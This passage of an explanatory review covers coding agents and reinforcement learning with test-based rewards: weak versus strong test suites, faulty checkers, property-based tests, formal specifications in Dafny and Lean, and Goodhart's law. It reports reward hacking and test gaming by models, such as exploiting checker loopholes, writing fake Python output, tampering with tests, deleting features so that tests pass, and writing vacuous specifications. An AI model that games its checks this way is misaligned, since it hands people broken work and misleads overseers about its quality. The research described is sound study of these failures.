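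The same study found that agents often rewrite functions that a library already provides, even when they have no test score to improve. With a minimal prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna never opened the supplied library in 24 per cent of its attempts. The Microsoft agents were less likely to overlook their libraries, having written them themselves, but a general habit of rewriting code may also have contributed to Microsoft's result.

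One good structural test would probably have caught the unused and missing libraries, but it wouldn't have restored the packaging files and unit tests that the agents stopped producing. Ma and colleagues propose a structural check as a future experiment, but they haven't tested how agents respond when they can run one while working.

### How far the result extends

The experiment covers one task and two models in one product, with three runs per condition. Newer models have since replaced both. Ma and colleagues claim to have shown that the behaviour exists, but not how common it is. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with other agents, and Crosley, who responded to it, accepts its findings without testing them.

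In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to build other AI agents. Eleven of the runs scored at least 90 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. The hidden cases exposed those failures because the behaviour itself was wrong. In the Microsoft experiment, by contrast, most of the demos worked almost perfectly, so further tests of them might well have passed.

Visible tests can also help agents do better work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents extended existing projects without seeing the tests for each new request. Letting them see the tests for earlier requests raised the scores of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 by 4 to 5 percentage points. These tests helped protect existing features and revealed names and conventions that the new work had to follow.

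In the main experiment of *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) found no gap between results on visible and hidden tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services five times each, revising its code against visible tests and tests of its own. All 15 programs passed the hidden tests. The specifications were short and precise. Each service was a single Python class that the tests used directly, so there was no separate demo where the working code could end up.

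## Training the same model on weak and strong tests

The agents in the Microsoft experiment reacted to test results while they worked, but their underlying models stayed the same. Training does change the model, and researchers can measure the effect of weak tests by training the same model twice on the same problems, once with weak tests and once with strong ones. One such experiment in July 2026 found that weak tests rewarded many wrong programs, yet the resulting model did almost as well on new problems as the one trained on strong tests. Other studies have found more harm from faulty checks, or more benefit from better tests.

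### How passes and failures change the model

The algorithm in the earlier leap-year example is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common choice for RLVR. It gives each program a score, called its "advantage", by comparing the program's reward with the average of its group. A positive advantage makes the model more likely to write such a program again, and a negative one makes it less likely.

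The table lists the advantages for three possible groups of eight. A "faulty" program is one that the weak tests accept and the strong tests reject, like the one that treats every fourth year as a leap year.

| Group of eight | Advantages with weak tests | Advantages with strong tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 1 faulty, 5 that fail both suites | correct and faulty +1.29, the rest −0.77 | correct +1.73, the rest −0.58 |
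| 7 correct, 1 faulty | all 0 | correct +0.38, faulty −2.65 |
| 1 faulty, 7 that fail both suites | faulty +2.65, the rest −0.38 | all 0 |

In the first two groups, the faulty program passes the weak tests just as the correct ones do, so training doesn't discourage the mistake, but it doesn't favour it over the right answer either. The third group is worse because only the faulty program passes, so it gets the strongest possible reinforcement. Strong tests would remove that reinforcement, but the group contains no correct program to reinforce instead.

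### Random errors and repeated errors

Much of the theory of faulty rewards assumes that errors strike at random. Suppose a checker accepts a share f of wrong programs and rejects a share r of correct ones, with a fresh draw each time. A correct program then earns 1 − r on average and a wrong one earns f. GRPO compares programs within a group, so the difference between these averages is what matters:

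J = (1 − r) − f

If f is 0.2 and r is 0.1, J is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. According to *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), training can work as long as J is above zero, meaning the checker accepts correct programs at a higher rate than wrong ones. In that case, the checker's errors mostly slow learning. If J is zero, the model learns nothing useful, and if J is below zero, more training makes the model worse.

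False acceptances often do more damage than false rejections, even when J is the same. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives figures from Rad's experiments on code. With J at 0.3, a model scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections. Without errors, it scored 20.8.

The survey also covers an experiment by Plesner and colleagues, who flipped unit-test results at random during training. When they flipped all the results in up to 15 per cent of groups, the best validation score stayed within 2 points of the score with correct results. Flipping 10 per cent of individual results lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In another study, on mathematics, a Qwen model reached 72 per cent with the rewards flipped on 40 per cent of questions, compared with 76 per cent with no errors. A Llama model of similar size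 collapsed when 30 per cent were flipped.

A test suite that accepts the "divisible by 4" function once will accept it every time, so more samples won't average the error away. The suite may have a good J over all the programs a model writes, but J is zero between this function and a correct one, because both always pass. Plesner and colleagues acknowledged that real checkers have "asymmetric errors and persistent biases".

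### The July 2026 experiment

To find out what such persistent errors do, Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps. Zhang rewarded one version using MBPP's original tests, about 3 per problem, and the other using the extra tests in MBPP+, about 105 per problem, and ran the comparison with 5 random seeds. Each trained model then wrote programs for 292 new problems, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval, and Zhang scored them with the extra tests.

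Zhang preregistered the main analyses, fixing the measures and the criteria for success before collecting the data. The central question was whether training on the weak tests would lower performance on the new problems by at least 1.5 percentage points.

On new problems, the model trained on the strong tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained on the weak tests, with a one-sided 95 per cent upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. On the training problems, the weak tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the strong ones, but this much higher training score didn't carry over to new problems.

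Both versions gained only about 2 points over the untrained model, averaged across the new problems, so a loss at the bound of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain. Zhang also warns that five seeds can't reliably detect a true difference between 0.2 and 1.5 points. The experiment rules out a large loss from these weak tests at this scale, but showing that the loss is negligible would take more runs.

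The strong tests also had flaws. During training, 2,821 programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Zhang checked all of them against written rules and confirmed that 1,342, or 47.57 per cent, were wrong. The uncertainty range is wide, from 36.4 to 60.5 per cent, because many of these programs came from the same few problems. Nearly all the others failed for reasons that weren't the model's fault. Some extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the problem ruled out, or required a convention that the problem didn't mention.

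Zhang's estimate started at 68.84 per cent and fell as the rules became more detailed. New rules could only excuse programs, so they could lower the estimate but not raise it. But the result also means that the "strong" reward withheld credit from some correct programs, which may have cancelled part of the benefit of rejecting wrong ones.

### Replications and exploratory results

Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each problem and calculated what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This audit took little computation and predicted where false acceptances would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Controlling for problem difficulty lowered the correlation only to 0.79. On the 77 problems that the audit flagged, 45.9 per cent of rewarded programs were false acceptances, compared with 2.1 per cent on the other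 173.

Zhang then repeated the experiment with two other small models, after preregistering the plan for both. The table also shows which results were exploratory, where Zhang chose or refined the analysis after seeing data.

| Result | Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | Llama 3.2 1B | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the audit and false acceptances in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 | preregistered |
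| Extra share of false acceptances on flagged problems | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points | preregistered |
| Falsely accepted programs confirmed wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% | exploratory |
| Advantage of strong tests on flagged new problems | 1.60 points | −1.39 points | positive but uncertain | exploratory |

The overall difference on new problems stayed below the 1.5-point margin for all three models, although Llama's uncertainty range exceeded the margin on the MBPP problems alone. Llama's higher share of wrong programs is the least reliable of the three results, because Zhang checked its programs less thoroughly and some of its failures were syntax errors.

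The last row gives weak evidence that training on weak tests does damage that doesn't show in the average, which would be the most worrying result if it held up. Qwen's version trained on weak tests did worse on new problems of the kind the audit flags, but five problems accounted for 60 per cent of the difference, and DeepSeek's result pointed the other way. Qwen's result justifies little beyond repeating the comparison with more problems.

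### Old mistakes selected, not new ones learned

Zhang found no sign that models learn during training which mistakes the tests miss and then make them more often. False acceptances made up 14.5 per cent of the Qwen model's rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2 per cent in the last. In a preregistered follow-up, the DeepSeek and Llama models trained for 800 steps with three seeds each, and the share of groups in which every pass was false didn't grow. The evidence is good for DeepSeek but weaker for Llama, whose runs varied so much that a four-point rise would have gone undetected about 63 per cent of the time.

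The untrained models also made the same mistakes. Zhang picked 11 wrong outputs that recurred during training and sampled new programs from the untrained models. Among the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, 9 of the 11 wrong outputs appeared at least as often as they had during training. The trained model also did not rely on one exploit. For the most common persistent error, the 55 programs confirmed wrong were all different. These checks were exploratory, but like the flat trend, they suggest that the weak tests kept accepting errors the models already made before training.

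The same data help explain why the strong tests helped so little. In 11.9 per cent of Qwen's groups with at least one pass, every pass was false, as in the last row of the GRPO table. On the leakiest problems, only 14.9 per cent of the groups with both passes and failures contained a program that passed both suites. In most of the rest, strong tests could withhold the reward from wrong programs, but there was no correct program to reward instead. GenProg had the same problem when its hardened suite rejected every bad patch and the search found no good one.

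### Checkers that ruin training

Repeated false acceptances can do far more harm than this. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimals. They started with a perfect checker and introduced one kind of error into it at a time. With the perfect checker, both models improved from about 20 to about 90 per cent correct.

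In one experiment, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", even if the answer was wrong. The model began its answers with that word and still did mostly sound arithmetic, but it stopped improving too early. In another experiment, the word was "python". The model began writing imitation Python code followed by an invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The final scores were 64.3 per cent for "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent for "python", compared with 85.6 per cent for the perfect checker, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey.

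To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated a pattern's "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage that a perfect checker would have given the answers containing the pattern. A positive value means that the pattern tends to appear in right answers. When they repeated the training with many different three-token patterns, the outcome depended on this value and on how common the pattern was at the start.

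| Pattern that the checker wrongly rewards | Tends to accompany right answers | Tends to accompany wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common before training | improvement stops early | performance collapses |
| Rare before training | spreads, and improvement stops early | fades, with little effect |

A checker's overall rate of false acceptances can be a poor guide to how much it harms training. When one checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, the models stopped improving before they reached their potential. Another checker accepted such errors in only one direction. It made strictly fewer errors at the start but did more harm, apparently because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

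False rejections did much less damage. Even a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English only delayed learning, because one model switched to Chinese and the other inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

Using a perfect checker every tenth step prevented most of the early levelling-off, but the researchers had to use it every second step to prevent a collapse. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded pattern and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

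A wrong program that passes a few unit tests is rewarded differently from these patterns. The word "python" earned a reward on every problem, so the model could adopt one habit and always win. The "divisible by 4" rule earns a reward only on problems about leap years, and a correct function earns the same reward. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent in a simulated payments app has to request money from colleagues who haven't paid for dinner. If it sends one request twice, the tests still pass. A run with the duplicate earns the same reward as a correct run, so training would neither correct the mistake nor encourage it.

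Training could still reward some habits across many problems. If most test suites never try an empty list, a model loses nothing by never checking for one. Leaving out the check might even help slightly, if the extra code sometimes introduces a bug that the tests do catch. Egashira and colleagues planted their errors in arithmetic problems, so their results show what a widespread loophole can do, but not how often ordinary test suites contain one.

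### Strengthened tests that improved training

A larger model gained more from better tests. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 programming-contest problems. Their method, RobustTests, first has a language model write programs that pass some of the existing tests but not all. The same language model then writes tests that a reference solution passes and at least one of these faulty programs fails. RobustTests groups the new tests by which faulty programs fail them and picks some from each group, so the suite covers many kinds of mistake.

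They compared this with other ways of producing tests, using about 40 tests per problem for each method. They trained the model with a pass-or-fail reward, then scored it on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems.

| Tests used for the reward | LiveCodeBench score |
|---|---|
| CodeContests+, the starting collection | 65.41 |
| Tests written directly by a language model | 65.75 |
| HardTests, which uses programs to generate inputs | 65.25 |
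| CodeContests-O, which revises tests after running them on right and wrong solutions | 66.21 |
| RobustTests | 67.84 |
| RobustTests without its check for invalid inputs | 66.02 |

Since the number of tests was about the same, the 2.4-point gain must come from the choice of tests. On HumanEval, too, the best way to choose a small suite was to pick tests that had caught other models' mistakes. However, the table gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

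As the last row shows, most of the gain disappeared without the check for invalid inputs, which discarded about 30 per cent of the generated tests. Even with the check, about 10 per cent of the remaining tests were invalid and sometimes failed correct programs. The researchers therefore tried a small partial reward for passing some of the tests. It raised the RobustTests score from 67.84 to 68.39, and it helped more when the invalid tests were left in, raising the score from 66.02 to 67.21.

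Removing false rejections helped with larger projects as well. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* compares models trained on SWE-Gym tasks before and after an audit for tests that reject correct fixes. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two other benchmarks. Filtering the original tasks by how often the model solved them brought no such gain. Such a filter can't help much when a suite accepts some correct fixes and rejects others, because the mixed results make the task look usefully difficult. The study leaves open how to remove false acceptances, so its gain is little evidence of how much they harm training.

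A fixed set of faulty programs may stop being useful as models improve and make subtler mistakes. *ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains a test-writing model on faulty programs that become harder to expose over time. Once the test writer can expose a faulty program, another model writes more solutions until one is wrong but passes the current test, and the test writer trains on that program next. The trained test writer produced a correct test that exposed the fault 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 16.2 per cent for an earlier trained model. Li and colleagues report that its tests also make a better reward for training models to write code.

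### Checking the tests before training

Zhang's audit needs only 16 programs per problem and a stronger test suite for comparison. Repairing the 18 worst of the 250 test suites would have removed about half of the false acceptances. A developer could therefore find and fix much of the problem before training, although some of those 18 repairs would be to the extra tests.

Another approach is to attack the checker directly with an automated program, which programmers call "fuzzing". In *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026), a program generates wrong answers of known kinds and feeds them to a deliberately careless checker and a strict version of it. Any answer that only the careless version accepts points to a gap in that version.

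In one comparison, Ray's weak code checker, which counted a program as correct if it printed the expected text, accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. Requiring the function to return the right value cut the number accepted to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero. Many of the rejected programs involved tampering, such as printing a memorised answer, but the hidden tests also caught unintentional mistakes on unusual inputs.

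Ray designed the strict checker with the same faults in mind, so its perfect record is unsurprising. The experiment was also small and didn't train a language model. Fuzzing is good for finding loopholes that someone can describe in advance. Sampling from the model that is about to be trained, as Zhang did, is a better guide to the mistakes it will make during training.

A strong language model might also catch bad programs by reading them, which Zhang explored separately. Given a correct program and a falsely accepted one from the small models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would rate the correct one higher about 89 per cent of the time. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written the falsely accepted program itself, the figure was about 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The two sets of programs differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the model's bias towards its own work. But it suggests that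 a model good enough to check a small model's mistakes may be much less useful for checking those of a model as strong as itself.

### Why the results differ

Gupta and Joshi conclude that an error's rate matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce it. That accounts for the sharpest contrast, which is between Egashira's models, which found a pattern that worked everywhere, and Zhang's, which had only scattered mistakes that each worked on one problem. Training length alone can't explain this difference, since Egashira's runs lasted 500 steps, about the same as Zhang's. Longer training might still matter for loopholes that a model rarely finds.

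It is harder to say why RobustTests brought a clear gain and MBPP+ didn't. One likely reason is that correct programs were more common in the RobustTests experiment, which used only problems that the model solved in 20 to 90 per cent of its attempts. Most groups of attempts would therefore contain a correct program for the better tests to favour. Zhang's small models seldom produced one on the problems where the weak tests let through the most wrong programs.

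The model's size could also matter because HumanEval's original tests missed a larger share of wrong programs from strong models than from weak ones, and the same may happen in training. Longer tasks add more behaviour for tests to miss, and Zhang cites reports that the pressure to exploit a reward grows with the length of the task. Both points suggest that the MBPP result understates the effect of weak tests on a large model working on whole projects, but neither measures that effect.

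The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey runs to September 2026, found no training studies on checking the work of agents. In an audit of SWE-bench, Rajan had called for a comparison of fixed and unfixed tasks with equal computing power. Zhang made that comparison on short functions, but no one has yet made it on real software projects.

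### Training agents with hidden tests

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen's October 2026 study, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, comes closer to that setting, though it has no weak-test version for comparison. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. In 1,000 of them the agent changed an existing project, and in the other 700 it produced a result in a command-line environment. The agent received a detailed specification but never saw the tests for the requested behaviour.

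The reward was the share of those tests that passed. For changes to existing projects, it dropped to zero if the agent broke any test of existing behaviour. A solution that passed all 12 new tests but broke an old one earned nothing, while one that passed 3 of the 12 and broke no old tests earned 0.25.

Partial credit also reduces the number of groups from which GRPO learns nothing. With a pass-or-fail reward, if each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that all eight have the same result is

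q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸.

If a model solves a task 10 per cent of the time, eight independent attempts will all fail 43 per cent of the time. With partial credit, those failed attempts can still receive different scores if some got more right than others.

The trained model did better on all six benchmarks the researchers tried. Its score rose from 60.1 to 64.8 per cent on SWE-bench Pro and from 31.0 to 43.4 per cent on DeepSWE, where the tasks involve adding new features to existing projects. It also solved 5 of 20 very long tasks, up from 1, although its training included no tasks that long.

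Mehta and colleagues then read pairs of attempts at the same task, one from before training and one from after. One task was to let functions in a programming language, both named and unnamed, have default values for their inputs. The original model wrote code that handled only unnamed functions, and its tests passed because they used only unnamed functions too. The trained model tested what the specification asked for, starting with the specification's example of a named function and then trying unnamed functions, definitions spread over several lines and other variants.

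In another task, the agent had to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, without removing any visible content. The original model succeeded partly by deleting two components, much as GenProg deleted the feature that failed a test. Before changing anything, the trained model listed what it had to keep.

Mehta and colleagues attribute the broader testing to the hidden tests, because an agent that can't see how its work will be judged does best by checking every stated requirement itself. This is plausible and fits the Microsoft experiment, where agents with access to the tests stopped writing their own. The hidden tests still influence the model through the reward, and the students in the bug-repair study learned to fit tests they had never seen from their scores alone. But those students submitted the same exercise repeatedly, whereas this model went through its tasks only about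 once, so it had little chance to fit any particular task's tests.

The study can't separate the effect of hiding the tests from the effects of detailed specifications, partial credit and the penalty for breaking old features, because it consists of one training run, with no second model trained on visible tests. The researchers work for Surge AI, which built the tasks. They chose their examples mostly from tasks that the original model had failed and the trained model solved, so the examples show how the trained model solved some of those tasks, but not how often it still tests too narrowly.

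## Replacing tests with a formal specification

Even carefully chosen tests check a program only on particular inputs. The alternative is to write a rule that the output must always obey. A property-based test checks such a rule on many generated inputs. For a file compression program, the rule might be that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. A computer can check this on thousands of files without anyone working out what each compressed file should look like, so a well-chosen rule partly avoids the oracle problem.

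Such tests find real bugs. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) had two AI tools write them for ten programs, including databases, compilers and deep learning libraries. The researchers filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and fixed 23.

Generated inputs are still a sample, so they can miss a rare fault like the one in the leap-year function. A formal specification defines the required behavior for every input in precise logic, and a proof checker can confirm that the program always satisfies it.

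### Specifying a sort

Suppose the specification for a sorting function is "the output is in order". A function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no two items out of order. The University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification* gives a second example, a loop that overwrites the array with the numbers from 1 to n.

The specification therefore needs a second condition, that the output contains the same items as the input. This is ambiguous if the list has duplicates. A common solution, described in a University of Maryland course, is to require every value to occur equally often in both lists. The table applies these conditions to the list 3, 1, 3.

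| Function | Output | In order | Same values | Each value equally often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| returns an empty list | empty | yes | no | no |
| writes the numbers from 1 to n | 1, 2, 3 | yes | no | no |
| sorts and drops duplicates | 1, 3 | yes | yes | no |
| returns the input unchanged | 3, 1, 3 | no | yes | yes |
| sorts | 1, 3, 3 | yes | yes | yes |

For a list of numbers, the first and last conditions together allow only one output. But if the items are customers sorted by surname, two people named Smith can appear in either order. Keeping them in their original order requires a third condition.

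### What a proof settles

Dafny is a programming language designed for proofs. A Dafny specification has preconditions, which the input must meet, and postconditions, which relate the output to the input. A verifier turns the program and its specification into logical formulas, and an automatic solver tries to prove them.

Because a loop can run any number of times, the programmer must also supply an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and remains true after each one. For a loop that finds the largest number in a list, the invariant might be that the result so far is at least as large as every number already read. When the loop ends, it has read the whole list, so the result is at least as large as every number in it. Verus works similarly for Rust programs. In Lean, a person or a model writes out a proof, and a small core program called the kernel checks it.

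A postcondition that states the full calendar rule would expose the faulty leap-year function, even if nobody thought to test 1900. But someone who believes that every fourth year is a leap year would write that rule instead, and the verifier would then prove the faulty function correct for every year. A proof covers all inputs rather than a sample, but it doesn't show that the written rule matches what the code is meant to do.

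### Provable but too weak

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) measured how often specifications allow too many outputs. In the paper, a specification is strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input.

Their tool shows that a specification is weak by making small changes to the program and keeping the versions that still verify. It runs these and the original on generated inputs. If two verified programs give different answers for the same input, the specification allows both answers. The tool shows that a specification is strong by having Dafny prove, from the specification alone, that two calls with the same input must return the same output.

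One program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its postcondition requires only that the answer isn't negative. The tool replaced the whole program with one that always returns 0, and the new program passed verification. It is wrong for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, where the right answer is 462.

Of 3,910 specifications, 3,323 were weak, but that total includes many that were meant to be weak, because the largest source came from asking a model for one strong and one weak specification per problem. The specifications labelled strong are a better guide. Among files with a single specification, 252 of the 359 that came from the request for a strong one (70.2 per cent) were weak. In a smaller collection labelled by hand, 19 of the 185 labelled strong were weak.

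Lahiri describes a specification that experts had also labelled strong, for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It requires every element of the result to be in both lists, with no duplicates. An empty list satisfies this specification, just as an empty list satisfies "the output is in order".

A weak specification isn't always a mistake, since a user may be happy with any of several answers. A strong specification can also be wrong, as when one in the hand-labelled collection allowed only one behaviour, which was not the one in the task description.

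Some specifications require nothing of the output. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny programs. With Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs for HumanEval, but 94.7 per cent of those had no postcondition. The model was probably following the example in the prompt, which had none either. The proofs were valid, but they covered properties such as termination, not whether the program's answer is right.

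The same researchers' system requires every proof to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11.48 per cent of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark and 14.82 per cent on another. Poor specifications are a likely cause, though faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also contribute.

Specialists also write specifications that are too weak, even in serious projects. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a verified distributed system that handled each request exactly once, although its specification didn't require that. When other researchers disabled the code that detects repeated requests, the altered program still passed verification. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) found five weak specifications in a sample of real-world Dafny code, about one for every 241 lines inspected.

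### SpecRL: a reward for ruling out wrong behaviour

If a model is rewarded only for writing specifications that verify, its easiest strategy is to require as little of the code as possible. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for strictness. The model receives a working Dafny program without its specification and has to write the specification, along with any invariants the verifier needs.

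Before training, a language model proposes inputs for each program. SpecRL runs the program to get the real outputs, and the language model then suggests plausible wrong ones. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty, the wrong outputs might be:

| Input | Real output | Wrong output | Rejected by "at least as large as every number" | Rejected if the result must also be in the list |
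|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | no | yes |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | no | yes |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | yes | yes |
| empty | −1 | 99 | no | no |

Both specifications apply only to lists that aren't empty, so neither rejects the last row. The reward is

0.05 (readable code) + 0.15 (compiles) + 0.30 (verifies) + 0.50 × share of wrong outputs rejected.

Each part counts only if the earlier ones succeed. The first specification therefore scores 0.625 and the second 0.875. A model scores zero if it changes the program, assumes what it should prove, or writes a postcondition that is always true.

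Huang and colleagues trained four small Qwen2.5 models on 4,389 programs and tested them on 232 longer ones from programming contests. They compared SpecRL with a reward that checks only whether a specification is at least as strong as a reference. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results with eight attempts per program.

| Training | Programs verified | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
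| Before reinforcement learning | 11.21% | 21.35% |
| Reference-based reward | 14.22% | 19.98% |
| SpecRL | 16.81% | 27.00% |

SpecRL improves each measure by a little under 6 percentage points. The paper's abstract reports these gains as relative improvements of about 50 and 26 per cent. The reference-based reward did less well because it stops rising once the model's specification matches the reference, which may itself be weak. In one case, the reference rejected 2 of 8 wrong outputs, the specification from the model trained against it rejected 5, and SpecRL's specification rejected all 8.

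Both halves of the reward were necessary. When the researchers trained a smaller model without requiring its specifications to verify, its specifications rejected more wrong outputs on a single attempt than with the full reward (29.42 per cent against 22.24). But fewer of its specifications verified than before training, because the model had learned to write strict ones that weren't true of the program.

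SpecRL treats whatever the program does as correct. Given the faulty leap-year function, it would record "true" as the correct output for 1900 and "false" as a wrong one. The specification "divisible by 4" could earn the full reward of 1, while the correct calendar rule would fail to verify and earn 0.20. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found this kind of mistake in specifications that models had written for incorrect programs. Of the specifications that wrongly verified, more had copied the program's error than were merely weak. For GPT-5.4 mini, the counts were 17 to 12 on one set of programs and 21 to 13 on another.

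### Proofs are now easier than specifications

VeriContest, a benchmark of 1,006 competitive programming problems in Rust, tests each step separately. In May 2026, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, reported these first-attempt results for GPT-5.5, the best of ten models:

| Task | Solved |
|---|---|
| Write the code from a description | 97.51% |
| Write the specification from a description | 57.16% |
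| Prove that given code meets a given specification | 13.82% |
| Do all three from a description | 6.76% |

By October, proof was no longer the obstacle. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) translated the benchmark's programs and specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them, at a median of $1.20 and 3.4 minutes each. Unlike the models in the May test, it could check and revise its proofs, and Lean may suit it better than Verus. But in Verus it also proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs.

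Results in Dafny depend on the task. The proof-writing system in *AxDafny* (2026) verified 92.7 per cent of the existing programs in DafnyBench, but only 28.0 per cent of the hard problems in a benchmark where it also had to write the program. According to *P³* (2026), most such benchmarks consist of selected single-function problems or code that already has annotations, so they are a poor guide to ordinary software.

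The 57.16 per cent for specifications is also several months old, and newer models may do better. This figure is harder to improve with confidence, because no proof checker can verify that a specification matches a description. Xie and colleagues instead tested specifications with correct outputs, which they should accept, and wrong outputs, which they should reject. The wrong outputs exposed 60 incomplete postconditions in the benchmark's own specifications. For example, the specification for finding the first and last positions of a number in a list accepted −9 and −8.

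### Who checks the specification

Tests are thus still useful for checking the specification. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote some postconditions that verified but were wrong or too weak, and ordinary tests exposed them. A person can usually judge a concrete example more easily than a formula. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that looks for inputs on which a model's candidate programs give different outputs and asks the user whether a proposed output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent.

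Specifications take time to write and read. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) needed several person-weeks of expert work to specify HumanEval's 164 short problems for *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* In VeriContest, the median specification has 26 lines and the median program has 33. A reviewer who reads the specification instead of the code therefore doesn't read much less, but also doesn't have to follow an algorithm step by step.

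### The case for formal methods, and the objection

Lahiri of Microsoft Research argues that AI produces code faster than people can review it, so people should review specifications and let a verifier check the code against them. Models can help write the specifications, and a few well-chosen conditions are useful even if the specification is incomplete. In a collection of real Java bugs, postconditions written by models caught one in eight.

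Verified software is also used commercially. A presentation from the makers of Lean (2026) describes SampCert, which generates the random noise that protects individuals' privacy in published statistics. SampCert has more than 12,000 lines of proof and runs in an Amazon service. For one kind of noise, it is more than twice as fast as a standard library. Such code suits proof well because mathematics already defines the noise it should produce and a small error can ruin the protection.

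The usual objection is that verified code can still do the wrong thing. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a function called `inc` that subtracts 1 but is "provably correct" because its declaration requires only that it take and return a whole number. The proof checker can also have bugs, though according to the newsletter these are much rarer than other failures of verified code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof that Lean accepted because of a bug, since fixed.

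Programs also rely on software outside the proof. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how automated testing of a verified compression program found two faults. One was in the Lean runtime, which the proof assumed to be correct, and the other was in a part of the program that had no specification.

A specification of behaviour leaves out code quality, as tests do. Claude's `LOG_WARNING` code would have met any specification of the output. Speed needs a separate specification, and a formal rule against an attack helps only if somebody has thought of the attack. In the Microsoft experiment, a proof that the demo's table sorted correctly would have held even if the demo didn't use the library, so someone would still have had to specify that the demo must use it.

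## Whether stronger tests make test-based rewards a safeguard

Unit tests, security attacks and formal specifications all stand in for what somebody wants from a program. If they supply the reward, training makes a model better at satisfying the stand-in. AI safety researchers disagree about how dangerous this is when the model passes the checks honestly. Some work on strengthening the checks until few wrong programs pass. Others argue that any fixed check will fail against a strong enough model, or that people or other models must review whatever the tests accept.

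### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. People usually shorten this to "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The table matches each with a case from the earlier sections.

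| Variant | What goes wrong | Example in code |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure is the goal plus some error, so selecting high scores also selects lucky errors | Sampling programs until one passes |
| Extremal | Strong selection reaches unusual cases where the measure no longer follows the goal | GenProg finding patches that delete the feature under test |
| Causal | Somebody raises the measure by a route that bypasses the goal | Revising a patch until the visible test passes, while the bug remains |
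| Adversarial | An agent with different goals exploits the measure | Tampering with the tests |

In the regressional variant, which is the simplest, a score equals true quality plus random noise. If the two have equal variance, something that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point above average in quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, and suggests that Bayesian reasoning can correct for this error. The formula for P(correct | pass) makes this correction. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate, because a suite can work well on ordinary programs and fail suddenly on the strange ones that a search finds.

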